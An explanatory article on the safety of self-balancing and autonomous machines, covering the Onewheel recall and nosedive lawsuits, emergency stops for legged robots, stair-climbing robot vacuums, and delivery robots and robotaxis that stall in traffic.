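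In November 2022, CPSC (2022) told owners to stop using all Onewheel models. It reported at least four deaths between 2019 and 2021, all from head trauma, and serious injuries including paralysis, after boards failed to balance their riders or suddenly stopped. CPSC's *Future Motion Refuses to Recall Deadly Onewheel Skateboard* (2022) adds that the company had refused the agency's request to stop selling the board and advise customers against using it.

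Future Motion replied that its boards were safe for people who followed the basic principles of any board sport. It said the overwhelming majority of riders stayed within their abilities and respected the board's operational limits. The comparison with other board sports is fair for ordinary falls, but a skateboard doesn't have a power limit that varies with its battery. Riders have to know where that limit is to respect it, and on a self-balancing board they learn this mainly from the warning.

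Future Motion agreed to a recall in September 2023. CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023) covered 300,000 boards, which could "stop balancing the rider if the boards' limits are exceeded". It again listed the four deaths, in at least three of which the rider had not worn a helmet. Owners of the four newer models were to install a software update that added a warning called Haptic Buzz. Owners of the two oldest models, the original Onewheel and the Onewheel+, could get part of the price back as store credit after disposing of the board.

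In *CPSC Recall & Firmware Update*, Future Motion still maintains that its boards have no faulty components and do not suddenly shut off, and that Haptic Buzz did not exist when CPSC issued its warning in 2022. The company's founder and chief executive, Kyle Doerksen, says the risk per mile or per user is about the same as for bicycles and far lower than for motorcycles. He gives no figures, so readers cannot check the comparison.

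### What the buzz adds

Haptic Buzz vibrates the motor to give the rider a warning they can hear and feel. The title of an earlier patent for a balancing machine, *Transporter oscillating alarm*, suggests that the idea of a warning through the drive isn't new. Riders are unlikely to mistake a buzz for a bump in the road or their own change of stance, which is a clear advantage over pushback.

It is less clear whether the buzz comes any earlier than pushback. CPSC says it alerts riders who are nearing the board's limits or have a low battery or an error, while Future Motion says it sounds when the rider is experiencing pushback. If the buzz and pushback start together, at the same threshold as before, riders are more likely to notice the warning but have no more time to respond.

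People suing the company argue that the buzz relies on the same overtaxed motor and battery as pushback, so it fails at the same moment. Tavrn, a company that retrieves medical records for law firms, sets out this argument in *Onewheel Lawsuit* (2026). The argument is partly right. The buzz should need less of the margin than a firm tilt-back because it alternates quickly between pushing forwards and backwards, so the board doesn't have to gain speed. But each forward pulse still needs some spare torque. A motor already at its limit can produce the pulses only by pushing less between them, which lowers the average push holding the rider up.

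Nobody appears to have published figures comparing falls with and without the update. CPSC's recall notice came out before most owners could install it, and Future Motion's announcement describes how the buzz works but reports no test of how riders respond. A useful test would measure how soon riders slow down after a buzz, after pushback alone and after both, at several levels of reserve. The company may have run such a test, but it hasn't published the results.

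### Can a warning keep up with the limit?

Suppose the machine in the table warns its rider at a fixed 5.5 m/s. At that speed on level ground with a full battery, it has 2.7 m/s² of acceleration in reserve and could go 4 m/s faster before running out. On the 10 per cent hill with a low battery, it has 0.4 m/s² in reserve and could go only about 0.5 m/s faster. A firm tilt-back would use more than half of that. The warning comes far too early in the first case and is nearly useless in the second, and making it stronger wouldn't help in either.

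A warning based on the reserve itself works better. If it started when spare acceleration fell below 1.5 m/s², it would begin at about 7.3 m/s on level ground with a full battery and at 3.8 m/s on the hill with a low one. Riders would be confused at first when a speed that was fine in the morning set off the buzz in the afternoon, but the warning would be correct because the limit would have dropped.

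Even this warning fails when the motor's reserve shrinks faster than the rider can react. At 5 m/s on level ground with a low battery, the motor has 1.7 m/s² of acceleration in reserve and the warning stays off. When the wheel rolls onto the ramp, the reserve drops to 0.7 m/s² almost at once. If the rider needs a second to notice the buzz and shift weight, and meanwhile leans forward into the hill, as people do, they may fall before they can respond.

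Stronger warnings help with gradual changes, such as rising speed or a draining battery, if they start early enough. For ramps, potholes and abrupt leans, the machine needs reserve power that it never uses in normal riding. The maker can provide this with a larger motor and battery, which make the board heavier and more expensive, or by starting the tilt-back at a much lower speed, which makes the board slower than its competitors. Early warnings also often go off when there is no danger, and riders who feel them on every trip may learn to ride through them.

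A helmet doesn't depend on the reserve at all. It can't prevent a nosedive, but all four reported deaths were from head injuries.

### The lawsuits

The court cases depend on whether the boards run out of power or cut it off. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2023) brought together 31 suits before Judge Beth Labson Freeman in northern California. The plaintiffs alleged that the board could unexpectedly stop or shut off and throw its rider at speeds of up to 20 mph (32 km/h).

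In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the claims in the consolidated class action. Bloomberg Law's *Onewheel E-Skateboard Maker Trims Most Nosedive Defect Claims* (2024) reported that the court called the tendency to nosedive "not a defect, but an effect" and required the plaintiffs to identify what in the design caused it. This was also reasonable from an engineering point of view, because any balancing machine will drop its rider when overloaded, so the fall alone doesn't show what went wrong.

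According to Tavrn's summary, the plaintiffs allege that Future Motion designed the motor to shut down when components come too close to their functional limits. Pushback may then fail to start before the shutdown, start too late to help, or get too little power because the motor is already drawing so much. Amended complaints also allege that the battery and motor are too weak. If a deliberate shutdown exists, it protects the machine but endangers the rider. Future Motion denies that its boards suddenly shut off.

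A record of motor current and battery voltage from the last second before a fall could help show what caused it. Current that stays at its maximum while the nose drops would point to an overloaded motor, and current that falls to zero first would point to a shutdown. Tavrn warns lawyers that installing the Haptic Buzz update may overwrite a board's event logs, and that disposing of an old board for store credit destroys it as evidence.

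A board should shut down once its rider has come off. According to Tavrn, a separate recall in August 2022 covered about 20,500 front footpads for the Onewheel GT that could fail to disengage after the rider got off. There were 813 incident reports and 11 injuries. A Onewheel needs to stop reliably once the rider is off, but never by itself during a ride, because a sensor error in either situation can hurt someone.

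Internal emails may add to the evidence. Daily Journal's *Future Motion escapes sanctions but might face steep rediscovery costs* (2025) reported that plaintiffs accused Future Motion of hiding emails about nosedive failures. A magistrate judge declined to impose sanctions but allowed new depositions at the company's expense.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Pending MDL Dockets By District* (2026) lists 160 pending suits as of 3 August 2026, up from the 120 Tavrn reported for July 2025. People often sue long after an accident, and the two oldest models never received the update, so the increase doesn't show that the update failed. The court had scheduled the first two trials for April and June 2026, but Tavrn found no reported verdict by late July.

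In May 2024, CPSC (2024) warned that similar boards made by Floatwheel, a Chinese company, could suddenly stop or stop balancing their riders. Floatwheel refused to recall the boards or provide the information CPSC requested, so the agency could not determine how many people had been hurt. It could only advise people not to buy or use the boards and caution that US ports might block imports. Neither this warning nor the Onewheel recall set a minimum power reserve for self-balancing boards.

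## Robots on legs: emergency stops and staircases

A self-balancing board should never switch itself off during a ride. Factory machines, by contrast, need an emergency stop, usually a red button, that halts them whatever they are doing. Robots on legs, which are now moving into factories and homes, face both demands because many of them, like the board, fall without power.

### Three ways to stop a machine

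Engineers sort stops into categories according to what happens to the power:

- A Category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once.
- A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under power and then cuts the power.
- A Category 2 stop brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

Standards for industrial machinery require an emergency stop to be Category 0 or 1, both of which end by cutting power to the motors. A motor that still has power can move again if its controller fails, so somebody with a hand in the machine would be relying on software. A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so very little has to work for it to succeed. It suits a robot arm bolted to the floor because the brakes in the joints close and the arm stays roughly where it is.

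A walking humanoid can't stay where it is. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans warns that cutting its power may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, because the robot can no longer catch itself. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems, but a rough calculation supports the warning. If a 68 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases

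$$E = mg\,\Delta h = 68 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 530\ \text{joules}.$$

European rules for robot mowers limit the energy of a collision to 5 joules. A person under the falling humanoid would absorb only part of its energy, but even one per cent would exceed that limit.

A Category 2 stop keeps a legged robot from falling, much like the balanced standstill in the cell that Ding and colleagues built. But a Category 2 stop doesn't qualify as an emergency stop, and it protects people only while the balancing software works.

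The remaining option is a Category 1 stop, in which the robot would halt, then sit or kneel, and only then lose power. An industrial arm only has to stop moving before its power is cut, but a humanoid also has to reach a posture it can hold without power.

In 2025 Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button", as Tech Briefs (2025) reported from a trade show. She also said no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. Wheeled warehouse robots protect people by stopping before they touch anything, a method that doesn't suit humanoids because their work involves touching things.

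### The button on a four-legged robot

Four legs make an emergency stop easier because the body can sink between the feet. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for its four-legged RBQ, describes a button on the robot's rear that puts all the joints into a state called High Damping. The joints then resist outside forces but no longer accept commands, and the robot may settle to the floor.

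A simple damped joint resists with a torque proportional to its speed, $\tau=-b\omega$, so it provides no resistance at all when it is still. Under a steady load $\tau_L$ it gives way at a speed of

$$\omega=\frac{\tau_L}{b}.$$

Stronger damping makes the robot sink more slowly but can't hold it up. On a level floor, a slow descent is what a four-legged robot needs. Damping would help a humanoid less, because a tall body on two small feet can topple over even if its knees hardly bend.

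Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors. The emergency button in the app is harsher than the one on the robot because it cuts power to all the motors, which amounts to a Category 0 stop, and the legs do not lock. On a slope, a staircase or a slippery floor, the robot can keep sliding or rolling after the power is off. An operator in a hurry may not remember which button does what.

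Emergency stops are more dangerous on stairs. A stopping distance of 1 m covers three or four treads. When the robot walks upstairs, its rear faces downhill, so anyone who presses the button there is standing where the robot would fall. The app lets the user stop the robot from a safer place, but the stop is less controlled. The robot may also stop or cut motor power by itself under certain conditions, including low battery, which is a good reason not to send it up a long staircase with little charge.

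After an emergency stop on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ, the operator twists the button to release it, makes the robot stand, and finds the cause before using the robot again. Looking for the cause first would be safer, because standing up already moves the legs. Rainbow Robotics also asks users to keep the button for real emergencies, since repeated unnecessary use can add risk by making the robot lose controlled stability. Users don't need to limit how often they stop a robot vacuum, but an RBQ operator who has read this warning may hesitate before pressing the button.

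### Getting down before the power goes

A gentler stop takes longer, and people keep moving in the meantime. Suppose somebody walks towards a humanoid at 1.6 m/s. If the robot needs $t$ seconds to finish its stop, and part of its body can end up $r$ metres from where it started, the stop has to begin while the person is at least

$$S = 1.6\,t + r$$

metres away. The figures below are invented, for a robot 1.7 m tall that is walking when the stop begins.

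| Response | Time $t$ | Reach $r$ | Distance $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power and fall | 1 s | 2.2 m | 3.8 m |
| Halt and stay standing | 1.5 s | 1.0 m | 3.4 m |
| Halt, kneel, then cut power | 4 s | 1.3 m | 7.7 m |

Kneeling is much safer than falling for the robot and anyone nearby, but it needs about twice as much distance. A warehouse aisle may offer nearly 8 m of clear view, but a kitchen offers less, so a household humanoid would do better to stop immediately and then kneel if the floor around it is free.

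Until a legged robot is down on the floor, it could still topple. Its fall zone, the area its body can reach in a fall, is a circle of about 9 m² around its feet, which is larger than the free floor space in many kitchens. If the designers can't rely on the balancing software, they have to add the robot's height to the distance for standing still, which increases it from 3.4 m to 5.1 m.

A robot that has lost its balance can still try a controlled descent by folding its legs to fall from a lower height or by turning away from a person. This takes less time than kneeling properly, but it needs working motors and free floor on at least one side, and it may break the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control Strategies for a Ballbot System*, a doctoral thesis on a robot that balances on a ball, Buzzetti points out that researchers have paid more attention to preventing falls than to controlling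 their consequences.

Bivans would rather make emergency stops rare. A robot could calculate its safety zone from its speed, the friction of the floor and the height of its centre of mass, and slow down or change course well before anybody is in danger. That should work in a warehouse, where a site-wide controller can also send the robot data on how crowded an area is. It helps less in a home, where there is no such controller and a child may run out from behind a door.

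### One robot, two standards

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance themselves. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the proposal for the standard, describes a gap in the existing rules: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around.

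ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft under committee review in June 2026. According to ISO's entry for the draft, it covers robots with legs or wheels that depend on active balance, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover machines that people ride.

Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work on the standards began in July 2025 and gives it three years, which would put publication in mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, so they may do so slightly before the standards are published.

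When the same humanoid works in a home, the draft refers its maker to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. The 2014 edition, which ISO wrote mainly for robots that fetch and carry, assist a person's movements or transport people, was still current in June 2026. By then, a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft before formal approval. It also covers professional and commercial service robots and adds material on functional safety, which is the reliability of the protective functions.

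The new edition may resolve little about humanoids that fall. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports an objection from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, that the update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. A maker could then identify and assess the hazard of falling and still have no figure for how hard the robot may land on somebody. There is a case for leaving such figures out while designs change so quickly. Novanta says the industrial working group is trying to define outcomes without prescribing the technique, but outcomes also need a number or a test.

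Research is filling the gap slowly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

China may get binding rules sooner. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced plans for mandatory national standards on humanoids, including their mechanical and electrical safety, and opened the plans for comment from 3 to 9 December. 周 and 张 (2026) reported the announcement for the news agency Xinhua in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The plans only propose writing standards, so they don't yet set limits for falls.

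### Vacuums that climb

A robot in trouble on a staircase may have no safe posture nearby. A tread is usually less than 30 cm deep, too shallow for a humanoid to kneel on, and the nearest level floor may be seven steps away. If the 68 kg robot in the earlier example fell from the top to the bottom of a flight 2.5 m high, it would release about 2,200 joules, four times as much as in a fall on a level floor.

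The first household robots to take on stairs in any number will probably be vacuums, which are far lighter. Companies showed three of them in 2025 and 2026:

| Machine | Stated range | Cleans the steps? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roborock Saros Rover | Straight, curved and carpeted stairs | Yes | No release date as of September 2026 |
| Dreame Cyber X | Steps up to 25 cm, slopes up to 42° | To a limited extent, going down | Announced for September 2026 at €1,199 |
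| Eufy MarsWalker | Steps up to 25 cm; straight, L- and U-shaped stairs | No | Announced for the first half of 2026 |

Roborock's Saros Rover is a robot vacuum with two legs that end in wheels. Vacuum Wars' *Roborock Saros Rover at CES 2026* describes how the robot raises its body level with the next step, rolls forward onto the step and folds its legs back alongside its body. Roborock has not published how high a step the robot can climb.

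The other two, Eufy's MarsWalker and Dreame's Cyber X, are carriers that an ordinary robot vacuum drives into. According to TechRadar's *I've seen two game-changing stair-climbing robot vacs in action*, both have four arms that rotate to lift the carrier onto the first step, and rubber tracks that take it up or down the rest. Engadget's *Eufy's MarsWalker allows its robot vacuums to climb stairs* reports that the MarsWalker works with only a few Eufy models. The Cyber X sweeps the steps as it descends, using brushes on two small arms, according to Notebookcheck's *Dreame Cyber X price revealed*.

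Reports differ on how fast Dreame's legged robot vacuum climbs stairs. Engadget's *Dreame's latest robot vacuum concept has slightly terrifying legs* gives 27 seconds for a flight, whereas GB News' *Dreame unmasks 4 new robot vacuums to rival Eufy and Roomba* gives 27 seconds for a single stair and a speed of 0.2 m/s. At that speed the machine would cover 5.4 m in 27 seconds, about the length of a flight. Tom's Guide's *Yes, this robot vacuum has legs and can climb stairs* also gives about a minute for going up and down, so 27 seconds must be the time for a whole flight.

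A staircase can also be within the Cyber X's 25 cm limit on step height but steeper than its 42° limit on slope. A staircase with 25 cm steps reaches 42° when the treads are $25/\tan 42^\circ \approx 28$ cm deep. In an old house with steps 22 cm high and 22 cm deep, the staircase slopes at 45°. If Dreame's slope limit applies to stairs, the Cyber X can't use this staircase.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of any of these machines in a home. Reporters have seen them on demonstration stairs at trade shows, and heise online described the carriers' 2025 performances as programmed routines that took a nerve-wrackingly long time. Such a routine shows that the tracks and arms work, but very little about how the machine would assess an unfamiliar staircase. Gizmodo's reporter saw the Cyber X struggle to stay straight even on its way down a demonstration staircase and worried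 that it would tumble. The MarsWalker looked steadier. In September 2026, the Rover took three minutes to climb the stairs, according to Tom's Guide's *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs*. The Cyber X was not yet on sale then either.

### Which drops are stairs?

An ordinary robot vacuum can turn round at every drop without distinguishing a staircase from the edge of a stage. A climbing robot has to drive over some drops on purpose, so it needs to detect what lies below the edge.

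A robot can't determine from the depth of a drop alone whether it can step down safely. An 18 cm drop may lead to another step or to a narrow ledge above a stairwell. The robot has to find a tread deep enough to hold it, check that the rest of the staircase is within its limits, and line itself up with the edge. It also has to detect the open side of a staircase without a banister, and obstacles such as a shoe on the fourth step. The Cyber X uses a time-of-flight camera to detect step edges, changes of slope and obstacles, according to Vacuum Wars. This camera suits the task far better than a simple infrared cliff sensor.

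Some staircases will remain hard. In a comment on *MarsWalker is here*, Eufy's announcement on its own forum, one owner hopes the machine will manage an old Victorian staircase with a 90-degree turn at the top. Eufy claims it can handle L-shaped stairs, but that doesn't show it can climb this one, because many old staircases turn on wedge-shaped steps that narrow to almost nothing on the inside, rather than on a flat landing.

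The robot can make the decision before it reaches the edge. Chamorro (2024) trained a controller that lets Ascento, a robot with wheels on its legs, climb 15 cm steps without seeing them. The controller has a stair mode that can be switched on or off. In a home, the owner could mark the staircase on the robot's map, and the robot would allow stair mode only there. It would still need a very accurate estimate of its own position, and the map wouldn't show recently left objects, such as a shoe.

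One advantage of carriers is that the vacuum inside can keep its old cliff rule, because it never drives down a step itself. Only the carrier needs an exception. The Rover, by contrast, has to switch between avoiding drops and going down them, sometimes within a few centimetres.

Climbing also changes how often a mistake can happen. An ordinary vacuum only comes near the stairs and turns away. A robot that goes up and down once a day travels 730 flights a year, and if it falls on a fraction $p$ of them, its chance of at least one fall in a year is

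$$1-(1-p)^{730}.$$

A robot that falls on average once in 1,000 flights of stairs has a 52 per cent chance of falling at least once in a year of two flights a day, and one that falls once in 10,000 has a 7 per cent chance. None of the three makers has published its robot's fall rate, and one successful climb at a trade show isn't enough to estimate it.

### Catching a fall on the stairs

*An Optical Flow- and Machine Learning-Based Fall Recognition Model* (Ong, Hayat and colleagues, 2025) names the risk of falling as one reason there are so few commercial staircase robots. Ong, Hayat and colleagues worked on recognising a fall from the motion in a camera image. A related study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), *A reinforcement-learning-based fall mitigation system for stair-traversing service robots*, deals with what the robot should do once a fall is recognised.

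Asia Research News' *A stair-climbing robot that catches itself when it falls* describes how Mohan Rajesh Elara's team added a three-jointed arm to the rear of a commercial-grade tracked robot. The arm braces against the stairs when the robot tips. The team distinguished five kinds of fall (one straight backwards, two pivoting and two sideways) and found that the arm needs at least three joints to cover them all.

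The controller learned by trial and error in simulation. In each attempt, a force knocked the robot backwards or sideways, and the controller set the arm's movement several times a second. It received rewards for ending upright and stable, and penalties for flipping over, falling off the stairs or moving the arm unnecessarily.

Five controllers trained in this way stopped the fall and steadied the robot in 69.4 per cent of cases on average. Hand-written rules succeeded in 38.6 per cent of cases and often made things worse by flailing the arm. When the trained controllers succeeded, they took 4.25 seconds on average. Without further training, the best of them succeeded in 87 per cent of cases on a robot 10 per cent larger, but did less well on a smaller, less stable one.

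The gain over hand-written rules is large, but a safety function has to do much better. Elara's team accepts that the result falls short of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard's lowest level for a function that acts only on demand requires it to fail in fewer than one case in ten. The arm failed in about three cases in ten, and even the best result on the larger robot doesn't meet the requirement. All of these results come from simulation. The team plans to move to a simplified test rig, then a full robot and real staircases, and to add mechanical brakes.

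The arm is still worth developing, because better planning can't prevent every fall; someone coming downstairs may walk into the robot, for example. Asia Research News also cites a multi-year field study in which robots built for stairs failed at least 35 times as often on stairs as on level ground. If that comparison is per hour, a robot that spends 3 per cent of its time on stairs has about half its failures there.

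Adding the arm also makes a Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, a worse choice. The arm needs power for more than four seconds to catch the robot, and a person who sees the robot start to tumble is likely to press the emergency stop.

### Does a wider design domain remove the edge?

RTL's *Dieser neue Saugroboter soll über zehn Zentimeter hohe Hindernisse klettern können* (2026) presents the Dreame X60 Pro Ultra Complete, a vacuum that should get over obstacles up to 10 cm high but does not climb staircases. If it can also come down a step that high, the 70 mm drop into a sunken living room, which is too shallow to register as a cliff on iRobot's sensors, is no longer a hazard. The robot still has a limit, but it can wait safely on the floor on either side of the step.

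On a full staircase, a robot can leave its design domain halfway up, for example if its battery runs low or the carpet on the next tread is loose. An ordinary robot vacuum with the same problem at the top of the stairs just stops, but a climbing robot has to hold its position, back down or reach a landing using whatever parts still work.

How bad this is depends on the machine. A carrier resting on long tracks could be stable without power if its centre of mass is low enough and its brakes engage automatically when the power fails. By the tipping rule for mowers, a carrier with its centre of mass 30 cm uphill of the lower end of its tracks stays upright at 42° as long as that centre is less than about 33 cm above the stairs. GB News mentions a triple brake system on the Cyber X but doesn't say whether it engages when the power fails, which matters more to a buyer than climbing speed. The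 Rover is harder to judge because it lifts its whole body on two legs at every step, and Roborock hasn't explained what happens if the legs lose power halfway.

Even if a carrier stops perfectly on the sixth step, someone coming down in the dark may trip over it, and its owner has to carry it off the stairs by hand. This is worse than a vacuum stranded on a landing, which only left the floor dirty.

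Notebookcheck calculates that the Cyber X will probably pay off only in homes with at least three floors to clean, and that two separate vacuums would otherwise likely cost less. Those vacuums could still turn back at every drop, because neither would need to use the stairs.

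## Delivery robots and robotaxis that stop in the street

When a delivery robot or robotaxi stops in the street, people who didn't buy it have to walk, drive or steer a wheelchair around it, whereas a vacuum stranded on a landing is a problem for its owner. Starship Technologies alone has more than 3,000 delivery robots in eight countries, according to *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026). A delivery robot or robotaxi that can't continue usually stops and waits for remote assistance from a person who acts over a data link, and other people bear the risk until that help arrives.

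### Where the robot stops

A delivery robot that stops on a wide pavement does little harm. But if it stops on a dropped kerb, the small ramp between pavement and road, a wheelchair user who is halfway across the road may be unable to get out of the traffic.

A robot can also get in people's way while trying to yield to them. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a video from Los Angeles in which a Serve Robotics machine repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. According to Serve, nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and it got in the man's way because of a safety function that predicts where pedestrians are going so that the robot can yield to them.

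On a ramp, the robot also has to hold itself in place. Kim Byung-oh runs the robotics lab of Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean delivery platform Baemin. He said the brakes on older Baemin robots engaged with a loud clunk that could startle pedestrians. The new model first holds still with its motors and applies the brake only when needed. This is quieter but takes power, so the brake should engage by itself if the power fails.

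### Fifteen minutes on a railway line

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. No injuries were reported, according to Patronis (2026), a letter from a Florida congressman to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

FOX 7 Austin's *Brightline train crushes delivery robot stuck on tracks in Miami* (2026) cites Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision. He said the robot had been on the tracks for about 15 minutes. An Uber Eats courier had already phoned the company to report the robot's location, and the train came within minutes.

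Fox Business' *Video captures train smashing into food delivery robot* reports that the robot belonged to Coco Robotics, which blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said that people monitor its robots in real time. If that is right, the robot broke down rather than making a protective stop. A remote operator can't drive a robot off the rails if its drive has failed, but can still phone the railway. A train travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 1 m/s² needs 30 seconds and 450 metres to stop, so its driver could do little on seeing a small robot in the headlights. A call ten minutes earlier would have left plenty of time, but it is unclear whether anyone called.

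Passers-by sometimes free a stuck robot themselves. Rojas mentions research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed one. Heavy robots are harder to push, and the newest Baemin robot weighs just under 100 kg, according to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026). A brake that locks when the power fails keeps the robot from rolling down a ramp, but it would also keep a passer-by from pushing it off a railway line. A release lever would solve this, though it would also help thieves. Where the delivery area allows it, the operator can leave level crossings out of the design domain.

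Patronis asked the NTSB whether it was studying autonomous vehicles at railway crossings, and pointed out that a collision with something larger than a delivery robot could be far more severe. Two days later, Lassen could not yet report whether the agency was investigating (*Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*, 2026).

### How a person takes over

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the ODD, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated system information or advice, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time.

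Hans and Walter (2025) explain in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that remote assistance works only from a standstill, so the vehicle has to stop before anyone can help, and the stop may itself hold up traffic. A remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, but needs a fast and stable connection. The comparison favours remote driving at roadworks. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, but the need to stop for remote assistance holds regardless.

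Robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance. Depending on the system, the assistant can correct what the vehicle has perceived, help it plan a path, or set waypoints or a whole trajectory for it to follow. Operators of pavement robots tend to have more direct control. According to Rojas, a robot reports its status to an operations centre, and an operator can take over and drive it when it has trouble with a crowded crossing or a blocked path.

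The operator sees the street through the robot's cameras, which limits how much a human can help. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* covers two crashes within three days in March. In the first, three internal sensors on a Serve robot failed at the same time, and the robot's video showed that the glass of a bus shelter was hard to see. Coco attributed the second crash, which involved one of its robots, to environmental conditions and "operator judgment".

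If the link fails, the vehicle has to stop or carry on without help. Brettin and colleagues review a method for cars in which the remote driver always keeps a clear corridor ahead that is long enough to stop in. As with the Create 3 at a cliff, that length includes the distance covered before braking starts. With a half-second delay, a car at 30 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 16 metres, while a pavement robot at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 2 metres.

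Stopping within 2 metres helps on a pavement, but on a pedestrian crossing it leaves the robot in the road. The robot would do better to check its link to the operator before leaving the kerb and, if the link fails during the crossing, to continue to the other side. This works only if the robot can finish crossing by itself. A robot that called the operator because it couldn't judge the traffic has no good option if the link fails while it is in the road.

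### What 99.2 per cent means

Baemin's robots in Seoul complete 99.2 per cent of their travel distance without human intervention, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). Woowa Brothers announced the figure on 2 December 2026, and there appears to be no published study behind it. The company measured distance, so the headline is wrong to give the figure as a share of journeys.

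On a trip of 1 km, the remaining 0.8 per cent is 8 metres. At its top speed of 15 km/h, the newest robot covers 8 metres in about two seconds. But 8 metres is also roughly the width of a two-lane road, so the human share could consist of the most dangerous part of the trip. (The headline of Rojas's article has staff steering the robots through every crossing. Nothing in Lee's report supports this, and a route that crosses more than one road per kilometre would exceed the 8 metres.)

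A share of distance doesn't show how often a robot needs help. If the human share is $q$ and an average intervention covers $\ell$ metres, interventions are on average

$$D = \frac{\ell}{q}$$

metres apart. The fleet of more than 20 robots now drives over 7,000 km a month and operates 14 hours a day. The table applies the formula to 7,000 km and a 30-day month, with invented values for $\ell$. The last column also assumes that interventions occur at random along the route.

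| Average intervention | One every | Fleet total per hour | 1 km trips without any help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 250 m | 67 | 2% |
| 8 m | 1 km | 17 | 37% |
| 40 m | 5 km | 3 | 82% |

All three rows are consistent with the published 99.2 per cent. In the first, almost every order needs a person at some point, and in the last, fewer than one in five does. Help given while the robot is stationary adds nothing to the human share of the distance. For example, a robot may wait at a kerb for ten minutes until an operator clicks to confirm that the way is clear, and then drive off by itself.

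Woowa's other figures are more informative about waiting. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17 per cent, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 per cent. The robots therefore covered about 40 per cent more distance per minute, which would be hard if they spent more time waiting. Faster hardware may account for part of the gain.

Woowa's remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but without the initial number, the drop could be from eight to one or from 0.8 to 0.1. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. Woowa attributes these gains to a monitoring system that gives operators specific tasks when a robot needs help, instead of having them watch every robot continuously. Under this system, a robot that doesn't detect its own problem, such as a wheel blocking a dropped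 kerb, may stay there until a passer-by complains.

### When many robots need help at once

Suppose $N$ robots each send $\lambda$ requests an hour, an operator needs $s$ hours for each, and $c$ operators are on duty. The operators are then busy for a fraction

$$\rho = \frac{N\lambda s}{c}$$

of their time. With 20 robots, three requests an hour from each and 30 seconds per request, a single operator is busy half the time. If snow triples the number of requests, 180 arrive every hour and the operator can answer only 120. The queue grows by 60 an hour for as long as the snow lasts.

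A company can staff for the average load only if its robots get into trouble independently of one another. Robots often get into trouble together because they share a street, a city and the same software. In late August 2026 a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago where a single robot would hardly have been in anyone's way. Coco said a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026).

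Waymo had the same problem on a far larger scale on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may first request confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in that a backlog delayed the answers.

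Some of the cars waited in front of the junction. Others stopped in the middle of it, and drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune puts Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so many cars probably stopped more than once, and the authority's figure probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars.

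People had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three out of 1,600 is a small proportion, but it doesn't reflect how serious a 40-minute delay can be for a patient.

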